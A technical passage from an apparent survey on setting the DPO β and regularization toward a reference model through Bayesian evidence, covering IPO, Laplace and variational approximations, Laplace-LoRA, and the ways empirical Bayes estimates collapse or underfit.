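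Real models also cannot represent every reward. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the representable reward closest to the true one, by a measure that weights each pair of answers by how often it occurs in the data. Near the reference, the set of representable rewards does not depend on β. In their example, three answers have true rewards 1, 2 and 0 and are equally likely under the reference. The policy has a single parameter, which raises the first answer's logit (its unnormalized log-probability) and lowers the second's by the same amount. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the probability of the first at the expense of the second, even though the second is the best.

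In the limit where the data contain only those comparisons, the model predicts the labels perfectly. By direct calculation, however, the policy's expected reward falls from 1 to 0.97 at β = 10 and to 0.85 at β = 1. The evidence does not measure this loss, which involves an answer that annotators did not compare.

### DPO as developers run it

The Gaussian prior is an addition to DPO, whose loss is only the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons. Minimizing that loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) instead describes the loss as a maximum a posteriori estimate, the peak of a posterior, with a prior proportional to exp(−β KL). But that prior would add a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which the DPO loss does not contain.

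The optimizer still does much to keep the tuned model near the reference, because training starts at δ = 0 and stops after a limited number of steps. Over a short run of T steps of plain gradient descent with step size η, the displacement is about ηT times the initial negative gradient. With a strong Gaussian prior added to the same loss, the optimal displacement is about 1/α times that negative gradient. Early stopping therefore acts roughly like a prior with α = 1/(ηT), and the scale of the learned reward depends on β²ηT instead of β²/α. This derivation assumes small displacements and does not carry over exactly to long runs or other optimizers.

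Kruzhilov measured how much the optimizer matters. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is −βσ(−βh), which equals −β/2 at the start, so lowering β also shrinks the updates. In runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and plain stochastic gradient descent, the initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%. At a fixed step size, the final divergence from the reference was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but it was close to zero at the smallest β tried. A simple model accounts for this shape. If training effectively stops once the gradient falls below a threshold t, the margin ends at

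h = (1/β) log(β/t − 1),

which is largest near β = 4.6t. At or below β = 2t, the policy never leaves the reference. In these runs t was about 0.0006.

Most developers use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. This rescaling cancels the factor β unless β is very small, and Kruzhilov finds that the cancellation is effective throughout the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. Adam removes one distortion, but the step size and the length of training still limit how far the parameters can move.

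Kruzhilov's runs also show that models with similar losses can be at very different distances from the reference. On one dataset, a run with β = 0.01 and a step size of 0.001 had almost the same validation loss as a run with β = 0.02 and half the step size. Their divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points. On another dataset, the divergences differed by a factor of about 10. The loss depends on β and the margin only through their product, so choosing β by the lowest held-out DPO loss has the same ambiguity as choosing it by the evidence. These pairs are not an exact test of the linear model, because they kept ηβ constant, where η is the step size, while the model calls for constant ηβ².

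### Unanimous preferences and IPO

Having no prior matters most when annotators agree. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider the case where everyone prefers one answer to another. The Bradley–Terry model can match a preference probability of 1 only with an infinite reward gap. Dividing an infinite gap by β leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy never gives the losing answer, however large β is. They conclude that the KL regularization weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

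Small samples can produce the same effect by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and ten will do so about one time in nine. With a single label per pair, every pair is unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also point out that DPO, at any β, gives probability zero to an answer that never wins a comparison in the dataset. Such answers are likely to be common when the space of answers is vast, and staying close to the reference would be safer for them.

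They tested this with three answers, labeling each pair once, so that A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on a policy that always gives A, at every β they tried. Evidence maximization would not have prevented this. If the three rewards have independent priors of variance s², the evidence for these labels rises steadily with s, from ⅛ at s = 0 toward ⅙ (again by direct calculation). Three consistent labels are therefore enough for empirical Bayes to choose an infinite s, which at fixed β removes the pull toward the reference model.

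A finite prior on the rewards restores β's influence. With s = 1.28, ten unanimous labels give a fitted reward gap of about 2, which moves the policy's log-odds by about 2 at β = 1 and about 20 at β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues similarly observe that reward models in the older pipeline underfit unanimous labels in practice, partly because developers regularize them, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still works. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model.

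Their remedy is identity preference optimization, or IPO, which replaces the log-odds of a preference by the preference probability itself. A probability cannot exceed one, so the incentive to separate two answers is bounded. The resulting loss is a regression,

IPO loss = average of ( h − 1/(2β) )²,

which pulls every margin toward the same finite target, 5 nats at β = 0.1 and half a nat at β = 1. For the ten comparisons between A and B, the fitted margins are as follows.

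| Labels preferring A | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.41/β | 0.10/β |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39/β | 0.30/β |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 0.50/β |

Under IPO, a unanimous preference gives A a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1.

Experiments with language models support part of this argument. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes on a summarization dataset with seven values of β. IPO generally ended closer to the reference than DPO at the same β. But β also clearly affected the final divergence under DPO, which the argument about optimal policies does not predict. Their main results come after a single pass through the data, long before any margin could become infinite, and the models share parameters across prompts, so fitting one label perfectly can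 make another harder to fit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as an additional form of regularization.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes IPO for controlling the ratio between two answers' probabilities without keeping either probability near its reference value. For example, suppose the reference gives answers A and B a probability of 0.3 each and a third answer 0.4. A policy that lowers A and B to 0.03 each and raises the third to 0.94 has a margin of zero between A and B, but its divergence from the reference is about 0.66 nats. DPO has the same problem because its loss also depends only on margins.

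IPO also does not provide a way to learn β from the labels. Its regression target is 1/(2β), so losses at different values of β measure error against different targets and are not comparable. Minimizing the loss over both β and the policy sends β to infinity, where the target is zero and the reference model fits perfectly.

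## Computing the evidence for a fine-tuned language model

For a language model, the evidence is an integral over millions or billions of parameters, and no one can compute it exactly. Practical methods approximate the posterior with a Gaussian, and the computation they need depends on how much of the posterior's shape the Gaussian captures. On preference data, each method fixes β and estimates the prior precision α, because the labels determine little beyond the ratio β²/α.

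### MacKay's fixed point

The condition for α that MacKay used in curve fitting doubles as an algorithm. Let δ be the displacement of the fitted parameters from the reference model. Let c₁, …, c_P be the curvatures of the negative log-likelihood at the fit, meaning the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives. A large curvature means that the data determine that direction well. The Laplace approximation gives

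log p(D) ≈ log p(D | δ) − (α/2)‖δ‖² + ½ Σ_i log( α/(c_i + α) ).

The first two terms are the fit minus the penalty. The sum is the logarithm of the posterior's width divided by the prior's width, over all directions. Setting the slope with respect to α to zero, with the curvatures held fixed, gives

γ = Σ_i c_i/(c_i + α) and α = γ/‖δ‖².

A developer would fit the model at some starting α, compute the curvatures at the fit, update γ and then α, and repeat until α stops changing.

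The example below, calculated directly from these formulas, has four parameters and an exactly quadratic log-likelihood. The last two columns show the result after α has converged to 5.88.

| Curvature c | Estimate without a prior | Standard error | c/(c + α) | Fitted displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 10 | −0.40 | 0.32 | 0.63 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
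| 0.1 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Starting from α = 1, the updates give 4.98, 5.83 and 5.88. The fourth column adds up to γ = 1.74, so the data determine fewer than two of the four parameters. The squared length of the fitted displacement is 0.295, which gives α = 1.74/0.295 ≈ 5.88. Dividing the number of parameters by the squared length of the raw estimates would give 0.84, because the very noisy fourth estimate dominates that length.

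With comparison data and a linear margin, the matrix of second derivatives is

β² Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ_iφ_iᵀ,

where p_i is the predicted probability of label i and φ_i is the gradient of its margin. Each comparison adds at most one direction with positive curvature, so γ cannot exceed the number of comparisons, however many parameters the model has. Every curvature is also proportional to β², so γ depends on α and β only through their ratio α/β².

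This structure makes the exact calculation feasible for small datasets. The matrix has the same positive eigenvalues as a much smaller one with a row and a column for each comparison and entries β² √(p_i(1 − p_i) p_j(1 − p_j)) φ_iᵀφ_j. For 1,000 comparisons and 6 million trainable parameters, storing the gradients at two bytes per number takes 12 gigabytes. For 60,000 comparisons it takes 720 gigabytes, so the developer would have to use a subset of the comparisons or compress the gradients.

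The exact evidence is available for the ten comparisons between answers A and B, so we can use them to check each method's accuracy. The table gives the prior width s obtained with each method, again by direct calculation.

| Labels preferring A | Exact evidence | Laplace approximation | MacKay's fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 18 | 4.4 |

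Both approximations work well when the labels are mixed. When the labels are unanimous, both approximations peak at a finite width, but the exact evidence does not. The likelihood then keeps rising toward a plateau as the reward gap grows, and a Gaussian centered at the fitted gap misses most of that plateau. The fixed point gives an even smaller width because it does not account for how the curvature shrinks as predictions become confident. A finite width from either method therefore does not show that the exact evidence peaks at a finite width.

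### Approximating the curvature

For larger models and datasets, the curvature matrix is the main obstacle. A model with 7 billion parameters has a matrix with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns.

Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, adapt MacKay's proposal to modern networks by using versions of the matrix that take less computation. They also update the prior during training instead of waiting for each fit to finish. The Laplace formula strictly applies only at a peak of the posterior, but *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) reports that their algorithm works in practice without reaching one. Gradient steps on the parameters can therefore alternate with steps on the prior.

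The usual simplification is the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which ignores the second derivatives of the network's outputs. For DPO, this gives the matrix shown above for a linear margin. That matrix is still too large to store for most networks, so further approximations keep only parts of it. A diagonal approximation keeps one number per parameter. A Kronecker-factored approximation, or KFAC, describes each layer by two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and so keeps some of the correlations between weights.

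Dropping the correlations can bias α upward. A standard inequality for concave functions shows that replacing the eigenvalues with the diagonal entries never lowers γ, and it can raise γ enormously when parameters outnumber data. Suppose that 1,000 comparisons have unrelated gradients of length one, spread evenly over 6 million parameters, with β = 1 and predictions near even odds. At α = 0.0025, the true γ is about 990. The diagonal formula gives about 98,000, which is impossible, since 1,000 comparisons can determine at most 1,000 directions. For the same displacement, the next update would make α about a hundred times too large. (This example is a calculation from the definitions, not a published result.)

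*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reviews two other criticisms of the Laplace evidence: it describes a single peak although a network's loss has many minima, and it is sensitive to the prior variance. The first may matter less in fine-tuning, where the model stays near its starting point. The second is a problem when comparing architectures under an arbitrary prior, but the evidence has to depend on the prior variance if we want to use it to estimate that variance. The review also reports that the Laplace evidence tracks test performance better when the prior variance is optimized, either for all layers together or for each layer separately.

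With a separate variance for each layer, the evidence computed on preference data could set how strongly to regularize one layer relative to another, even though it cannot set the overall β. If layer l has precision α_l and the margin is linear, the same substitution as before shows that the labels determine each β²/α_l, so β cancels from the ratio of two layers' precisions.

### Laplace-LoRA

Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes most of a language model's parameters from the evidence calculation. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable product BA of two thin matrices, called an adapter. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) applies the Laplace approximation to the adapters alone. Its rank-8 adapters for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 together have about 6 million parameters.

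Laplace-LoRA starts after ordinary fine-tuning has finished. It places a zero-mean Gaussian prior with precision α on the adapter parameters and computes a KFAC approximation to the curvature at the fine-tuned weights. It then improves α by gradient ascent on the Laplace evidence. One of the two KFAC matrices for each adapter would be as large as the original weight matrix, so the method stores a low-rank version of it. Computing the determinant in the evidence then requires only a matrix with a few dozen rows, so each step on α takes little compute.

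Setting the adapter to zero recovers the base model, so a zero-mean prior on the adapters is centered on a reference model. Laplace-LoRA sets the precision of that prior by maximizing the evidence. This is close to using the evidence to set the strength of regularization toward π_ref, although the tasks were classification rather than preference learning.

Yang and colleagues, however, leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged and use the posterior to average predictions over nearby weights, so the prior does not shrink the weights themselves. To shrink them using the estimated α, a developer would have to train again with the penalty (α/2)‖δ‖², recompute the curvature and repeat, as in MacKay's algorithm. The usual LoRA initialization adds another difficulty. It sets B to zero but A to random values, so the distance from zero includes A's starting values, which do not depend on the data.

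Yang and colleagues tested calibration on six sets of common-sense questions. On Winogrande-small, a task about resolving ambiguous pronouns, the average gap between the fine-tuned model's confidence and its accuracy was 31 percentage points. Laplace-LoRA reduced it to 2 points, while accuracy stayed at about 67%. The whole procedure used 1–5% more memory than ordinary fine-tuning. A diagonal approximation to the curvature did not consistently improve results, which agrees with the argument above that correlations between weights matter.

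Later results for Laplace-LoRA are less favorable. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared Bayesian adapter methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that Laplace-LoRA performed inconsistently across datasets and that its memory use made it hard to scale. The paper measured memory during prediction, while Yang and colleagues measured it during fine-tuning, so the two findings are compatible. A developer who wants only α could skip the memory-intensive Bayesian predictions.

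Samplawski and colleagues also question the benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Such a dataset mainly tests calibration, and simply rescaling the output probabilities using a validation set often did as well as the Bayesian methods. In their own experiments, the Bayesian methods showed the clearest gains with little training data. But Laplace-LoRA did worse than the other Bayesian methods in an active-learning test that began with ten labeled examples. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature, which an evidence-based α would also depend on.

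For preference data, the label has two possible values, so the curvature formula above applies directly, but the product BA changes the scale relation. If the margin is linear in BA, multiplying both A and B by √β absorbs β into the adapter, and the prior variance of the rescaled matrices becomes β/α. The labels then determine β/α instead of β²/α. This also follows from the definitions, and it means that a value of α estimated for adapters does not transfer to a prior on full weights.

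### Learning the prior variance during training

The method of Harvey and colleagues goes further by training the weights and the prior together. Its prior for the network's existing weights is a Gaussian centered on their pretrained values, with variance 1/α. A separate zero-mean prior covers the new output layer that each classification task needs. Preference fine-tuning adds no such layer, so only the first prior would apply.

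Training adjusts an approximate posterior, which is a Gaussian with mean w̄ and a single variance v shared by all parameters. The objective is the ELBO, the expected log-likelihood under this Gaussian minus its KL divergence from the prior. At each step, the algorithm

1. draws one set of weights from the approximate posterior,
2. uses the gradient of the ELBO at those weights to update w̄ and v, and
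3. resets the prior variance to its best value given w̄ and v.

The last step has a closed form. If w_ref denotes the pretrained weights and P is their number,

1/α = v + ‖w̄ − w_ref‖²/P.

The best prior variance is thus the posterior variance plus the average squared displacement. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024) derive this formula in *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, an earlier version of the work, by setting the slope of the KL term with respect to the prior variance to zero. No other term involves the prior variance, so the formula would stay the same if the likelihood were σ(βh) for each comparison.

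The update is closely related to MacKay's but differs because all directions must share one variance. If each direction had its correct posterior variance, 1/(c_i + α), then v would be the average of these variances. Multiplying both sides of the update by Pα and rearranging would then give α‖δ‖² = γ, as before.

### Why a shared variance underfits

For a quadratic log-likelihood, the best shared variance is v = 1/(c̄ + α), where c̄ is the average curvature and α is the prior precision. When parameters far outnumber data, most directions have almost no curvature, so c̄ is close to zero and v is close to the prior variance. The approximate posterior is then nearly as wide as the prior, even in the few directions that the data determine well. Weights drawn from it have large random errors in those directions, and the only way to reduce the errors is to make the prior narrower.

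The four-parameter example shows the size of the effect. Adding 996 parameters about which the data say nothing leaves the exact evidence unchanged, so α stays at 5.88. Maximizing the ELBO with a shared variance gives α = 12 with the original four parameters and about 25 with all 1,000. The comparison is starker for a prior variance of 1. Relative to fixing the weights at the reference, such a prior improves the penalized fit by 13.2 nats. The exact evidence charges 3.9 nats for the extra width, leaving a clear gain. The ELBO charges 53 nats and so prefers not to move at all. (These figures also come from direct calculation.)

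Harvey and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a regression model with random features. With unit prior variance, noise variance σ_y² and a matrix Φ that holds the features of the training examples, the best shared posterior variance is

v = P / ( tr(ΦΦᵀ)/σ_y² + P ).

As P grows with the number of examples fixed, the trace stays about the same, so v tends to 1, the prior variance. The proof covers only this model, but experiments in the same paper found the same problem in deep networks. One experiment adapted ResNet-50, an image classifier, to the CIFAR-10 dataset using 1,000 training images, and the solution that the standard ELBO favored had a test accuracy of 28.6%. During training, the approximate posterior moved toward the prior, with the KL term approaching zero, while the likelihood did not visibly improve.

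Their remedy is to multiply the expected log-likelihood by

κ = P/N,

the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. They call the result the data-emphasized ELBO. For the regression model, they prove that the posterior variance now stays below the prior variance however large P becomes. On the same CIFAR-10 task, test accuracy rose to 87.3%.

The data-emphasized ELBO saves time because it needs fewer runs. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the grid search took 88.5 hours for 144 runs, one for each combination of 36 settings of the two prior variances and four learning rates. The data-emphasized ELBO needed one run per learning rate and took 2.2 hours in total. The method of Immer and colleagues, with a diagonal approximation to the curvature, took 4.7 hours. The table compares mean test accuracies for ResNet-50.

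| Center of the prior | Training images | Grid search | Diagonal Laplace | Data-emphasized ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | 1,000 | 88.7% | 72.0% | 88.5% |
| Pretrained weights | 50,000 | 97.3% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Zero | 1,000 | 87.7% | 88.2% | 87.1% |
| Zero | 50,000 | 97.0% | 96.9% | 92.9% |

Diagonal Laplace matches grid search when the prior is centered on zero but does much worse when it is centered on the pretrained weights, the case that resembles a pull toward a reference model. The overcounting described above may be the reason. In the update α = γ/‖δ‖², an inflated γ matters less when ‖δ‖² includes the full size of the pretrained weights. When the prior is centered on those weights, ‖δ‖² starts at zero and stays small, so an inflated γ can keep the model from moving away from them. This explanation is inferred from the formula and would need its own experiment.

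For preference fine-tuning, the method would still require trying several learning rates. If each run used as many GPU-hours as the average run in Mahadik and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter sweep, four runs would take about 400 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of the sweep's total. This assumes that drawing random weights adds little time, as in the image experiments, where a run took 33 minutes compared with 37 for ordinary training. The four runs would find a suitable α for one chosen value of β, but they would not set β itself.

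### The price of multiplying the likelihood

The data-emphasized ELBO works well in these experiments, but maximizing it is not empirical Bayes in the ordinary sense, because it is the ELBO for a dataset that contains κ copies of every example. With 6 million adapter parameters and 1,000 comparisons, κ is 6,000, so each label counts as 6,000 independent annotations.

In the 2024 version, Harvey and colleagues defend the change by pointing out that the objective is still a lower bound on the log evidence. Class labels and preference labels are both discrete, so their log probabilities are never positive, and multiplying them by a number above one can't raise the objective. But the bound can be extremely loose. If the model gives the 1,000 labels an average log probability of −0.5, the emphasized likelihood term is −3 million, while the log evidence under the best prior is at least −693, the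 value for a model that predicts even odds every time. A bound this far below the log evidence need not peak at the same α. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose and argue that what matters is which prior variances it favors, so the objective has to be justified by how well the resulting models perform.

Under the ordinary evidence, more labels with the same pattern count for more against the prior, which is an attractive property. The factor also removes this property, because the total weight on the data, κN, always equals P. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons gets the same total weight as one of 1,000 if the average log-likelihood is the same. Doubling the rank of the adapters, however, doubles κ and therefore the weight on the data, even though the annotators have supplied no new labels.

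A developer who took α from this method and used it in ordinary training would make a serious error. The weights that maximize

κ log p(D | w) − (α/2)‖w − w_ref‖²

also maximize the ordinary log-likelihood with penalty (α/(2κ))‖w − w_ref‖². The precision to carry over is therefore α/κ. Using α itself in the example would make the pull 6,000 times too strong.

κ is thus a new strength setting. When Harvey and colleagues made it much larger than P/N, the results resembled training with no penalty, and at κ = 1 the model underfit. The rule κ = P/N gave competitive accuracy across their datasets, which is useful evidence for image and text classifiers. They say themselves that its wider applicability needs more support, and they suggest that heavy data augmentation might call for a different value. Preference data differ from their classification tasks in ways that could matter as much, including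 noisy labels and answers made up of many tokens. If developers had to find κ by trial runs for each new dataset, they would have replaced one sweep with another.

### Attempts on preference data

As of December 2026, no published method appears to set β in preference fine-tuning by maximizing a marginal likelihood. The components exist, but the closest experiments either use classification labels or fit something other than a language model's weights.

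The closest precedent with comparison data is *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in which eight language models write mathematics problems for one another. Each attempt at a problem is treated as a contest between the answering model and the problem, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the answer survives criticism. This probability depends on the answering model's strength, the skill of the model that wrote the problem at writing hard ones, and an adjustment for each problem. Each group of parameters has a Gaussian prior centered on zero.

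Marro and colleagues use the Laplace evidence to choose the widths of these priors. For each candidate width, they fit a penalized logistic regression, compute the curvature at the fit and evaluate the evidence, first on a coarse grid and then with local refinement. They need no diagonal or Kronecker approximation because there are only a few hundred parameters and the curvature matrix is mostly zeros. The estimated prior standard deviations are 4.5 for answering strength and 5.8 for problem-writing skill. They fix the third, for individual problems, at 1, which they call arbitrary.

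Several models attempt each problem, and each model attempts many problems, so the comparisons share parameters. As in the language-model case, this sharing makes it possible to estimate the prior's width from the labels. The estimates are still rough, because each of the two fitted widths describes the spread of only eight values. The benchmark also has no counterpart to β, because its parameters are already strengths in Bradley–Terry units, and expressing them doesn't require moving a policy away from a reference model.

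A developer could also apply this calculation to a reward model. Cercola and colleagues apply their Laplace approximation to a final layer with only about 512 parameters, so they can compute the exact matrix of second derivatives. A developer could use the same matrix to compute γ and an evidence-based prior width for that layer. This would set the prior for the reward model, but the developer would still need to choose the KL weight β for the policy trained against it.

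## When maximizing the evidence picks a bad value

Maximizing the evidence can give a prior precision that a developer should not use, even when the evidence is computed exactly. The clearest failure is collapse, where the estimate lands at the edge of its range and the data no longer move the model at all. The Gaussian means model is simple enough to show exactly when collapse happens.

### When the estimated prior variance is zero

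The model has p unknown displacements and one noisy measurement of each, Y₁, …, Y_p, with known noise variance σ². The prior gives every displacement mean zero and variance v, so v = 1/α. Each measurement then has variance v + σ², and the average squared measurement, ‖Y‖²/p, is an estimate of that total. Datta, Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Global-Local Regularization*, prove that the evidence peaks at

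v̂ = max(0, ‖Y‖²/p − σ²).

If ‖Y‖² is at most pσ², the estimate is zero, and the posterior then sets every displacement to exactly zero.

For example, take p = 10 and σ² = 1. If ‖Y‖² = 25, the estimated variance is 1.5, and the fit keeps v̂/(v̂ + σ²) = 60% of each measured displacement. If ‖Y‖² = 9, the estimate is zero and the fit keeps nothing. (The numbers for this example come from direct calculation.)

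Collapse can easily happen when the displacements are small but nonzero. If their true variance is 0.1, the variance estimated from ten measurements is zero with probability 0.48. This probability falls to about 0.27 with 100 measurements and 0.02 with 1,000. Datta and colleagues describe collapse as possibly rare, which is fair when the data are plentiful or the displacements are large compared with the noise.

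The evidence only weakly favors the estimate over some other values of v. With ‖Y‖² = 9, the evidence is 93% of its maximum at v = 0.1 and 59% at v = 0.5. The data are therefore compatible with a modest displacement, but empirical Bayes keeps only the value of v that maximizes the evidence.

MacKay's update for α gives a visible warning. In this model it becomes

new α = (p/‖Y‖²)(1 + α).

When ‖Y‖² = 25 and α starts at 1, the updates give 0.80, 0.72 and 0.69, and converge to 0.67. When ‖Y‖² = 9, the same start gives 2.2, 3.6 and 5.1, and α keeps growing without converging. A developer who stops after ten updates gets α = 22, and one who stops after twenty gets 80. These values depend mainly on when the developer stopped, even though they look like ordinary estimates.

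Preference data allow a check before any training. The earlier condition for the evidence to rise as the prior widens from zero is equivalent to

‖Σ_i φ_i‖² > Σ_i ‖φ_i‖²,

where φ_i is the gradient of the margin for comparison i at the reference model. The right-hand side is the value that the left-hand side would have on average if every label were a coin flip, so it plays the part of pσ². If the inequality fails, as it did when 6 of 10 comparisons favored one answer, the evidence falls as the prior starts to widen. It could still have a higher peak at a larger width, so the developer should also evaluate it at a few widths away from zero.

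### Certainty from a small lead

Maximizing the evidence can also give the opposite extreme, an infinite prior width s, as it did in the ten-comparison example when the labels were unanimous. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and Empirical-Bayes Multiplicity Adjustment in the Variable-Selection Problem*, show that the problem extends to variable selection in linear regression. In their setting, each candidate variable enters the model independently with the same unknown probability, which empirical Bayes estimates by maximizing the evidence. The estimate is exactly 0 if the model with no variables has the largest marginal likelihood, even by a tiny amount, and exactly 1 if the model with every variable does.

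The proof uses the fact that the evidence for an inclusion probability is a weighted average of the individual models' marginal likelihoods, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only when the prior puts all its weight on that one model, which is possible only for the empty model and the full model.

Suppose a developer applies this method to decide which of two layers to fine-tune. The marginal likelihood is 1.1 for training neither layer and 1.0 for each of the other three options. Empirical Bayes assigns probability 1 to training neither. Averaging over a uniform prior on the inclusion probability gives that option a probability of 35%, which much better reflects a marginal likelihood only 10% higher than the others.

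Scott and Berger do not reject empirical Bayes in general. In a simulation with 10 real variables and 90 irrelevant ones, an analysis that gave all models equal prior probability selected 10 irrelevant variables, while empirical Bayes selected none and nearly matched the choices of a full Bayesian analysis. But they find that empirical Bayes and the full Bayesian analysis can differ seriously even when the estimated probability converges to the true one. The estimate can also be exactly 0 when the empty model does not have the most support. Suppose that, in the two-layer example, the marginal likelihood is 1 for training neither layer, 1.1 for training only the first, 0.5 for training only the second, and 0.5 for training both. Direct calculation still gives an estimate of 0, although training only the first layer has the most support.

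### Whether more data prevents collapse

Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012) show in *Bayes and empirical Bayes* that, under regularity conditions, as data accumulate the estimate approaches the setting that gives the true parameters the highest prior density. For a Gaussian prior centered on the reference, that setting is a variance equal to the average squared displacement of the true parameters from the reference, which is a reasonable target.

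The exception is when the true displacement is zero. The prior density at the reference then grows without limit as the variance shrinks, so the best variance is zero. Petrone and colleagues show this for a standard prior in linear regression. When all the true coefficients are zero, the probability of estimating the variance as zero does not vanish as the dataset grows. In the limiting distribution they give, it is about 68% with one coefficient and 56% with ten. When any true coefficient is nonzero, the probability goes to zero.

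How much this matters depends on whether the developer needs only the policy or also the posterior. If the labels contain no preference that the model could learn, the policy should stay at the reference, but the posterior is still wrong because it expresses complete certainty. A system that used it to decide which comparisons to collect next, as Cercola and colleagues do with their reward model, would treat every new comparison as uninformative. Real preference datasets almost always contain some signal, so in practice the policy is mostly at risk of collapsing when the dataset is small or noisy.

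Petrone and colleagues advise against maximizing the evidence over scale settings unless strong shrinkage is the aim. Since α is a scale setting, the advice applies directly to learning how strongly to regularize toward a reference model.

### Keeping the estimate off the edge

*Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (Rognon-Vael and Rossell, 2025) gives three practical fixes for collapse: excluding the extreme values, putting a weak prior on the setting and maximizing the evidence times that prior, or starting from a moderate value and stopping before the maximum. Scott and Berger's comparison suggests averaging over the setting instead of choosing one value.

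In the Gaussian means example, the fit keeps a share q = v/(v + σ²) of each measured displacement. The table compares q under four methods, again by direct calculation.

| Method | ‖Y‖² = 9 | ‖Y‖² = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the evidence | 0% | 60% |
| Maximize the evidence times a prior density proportional to q | 33% | 64% |
| Average over a uniform prior on q | 24% | 53% |
| Apply one MacKay update from α = 1 | 31% | 56% |

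All three alternatives keep the estimate away from zero in the difficult case and change it little in the easy one. A uniform prior on q works for averaging but doesn't help with maximizing, because multiplying the evidence by a constant leaves its peak at zero. A prior meant for maximizing has to vanish at the edge. The single update depends heavily on its starting point, and from α = 100 it would keep less than 1% of the displacement. Excluding extreme values is the least informative fix, because the estimate then equals whatever limit the developer picked.

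Averaging seems the best default when the developer has enough compute. With a single setting, it requires only the evidence and the fit at perhaps ten or twenty widths. Datta and colleagues also report that a prior on a scale should be relative to the noise. In a toy example with two observations, a prior on the absolute scale could give a posterior with two peaks, and tying the scale to the noise avoided this. For comparisons, the natural choice is a prior on s = β/√α, which is already in Bradley–Terry units. A log-normal prior on s falls to zero as s approaches zero or infinity, so it also gives a finite answer when labels are unanimous.

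### A good score for the prior can mean a worse trained model

Maximizing the evidence can pick a poor value even when that value is well inside its range. The evidence measures how well the prior predicts the training data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this can be a poor guide to how well the trained model predicts new data, even when the calculation is exact and the prior is reasonable.

Maximizing the evidence can create a bias toward underfitting. Lotfi and colleagues consider a Gaussian prior centered on zero when the best parameters are far from zero, some mediocre ones are close to it, and everything in between fits badly. A prior wide enough to reach the best parameters must also put probability on the badly fitting ones in between, which lowers the evidence.

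The size of the effect can be calculated directly in a one-parameter example. Suppose the likelihood is 1 when the weight is within 1 of zero, 100 when it is within 0.1 of 10, and 0 everywhere else. A prior with standard deviation 0.3 has evidence of about 1. The best wide prior has a standard deviation of about 9 and evidence of only 0.57. Empirical Bayes therefore picks the narrow prior, and the fit stays near zero even though weights near 10 have a likelihood 100 times higher. If the dataset doubles with the same pattern, the likelihoods are squared and the evidence for the wide prior rises to about 48, so empirical Bayes picks a wide prior instead.

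In preference data, small changes to the reference model, such as slightly longer answers, could easily predict many of the labels, while a better account of what annotators value might require a much larger change. With too few comparisons, the evidence would then favor a prior that allows only the small changes.

Lotfi and colleagues show how long the bias can last. They generated data from a curve made of nine frequencies and compared a model with all nine against one with only the lowest three. With 100 data points, the log evidence was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger one, although the larger model fit the true curve much better. The larger model made better predictions after about 50 points, but its total evidence did not catch up until 297. By the chain rule, the log evidence is the sum of the log probabilities a model gives each point after seeing the earlier ones,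 so the larger model's very poor early predictions still lower its total however good the later ones become.

Changing the prior solved the problem in this case, because the nine-frequency model's low evidence had come from a prior with the wrong shape. The true coefficients were smaller at higher frequencies. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the model a prior with the same pattern, it had the higher evidence and made almost the same final predictions as before. A prior with a single α for all the weights of a language model may also have the wrong shape, since some layers probably need to move more than others.

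### Overfitting the prior

One response is to make the prior more flexible. MacKay advised researchers to look for new model structures when evidence and generalization disagree, and he found that giving each layer its own prior width improved both. Lotfi and colleagues warn that too much flexibility leads to overfitting, because a prior concentrated on one overfitted solution can have very high evidence. Such a prior is simple in the sense relevant to the Occam factor, because it can generate little except the observed dataset.

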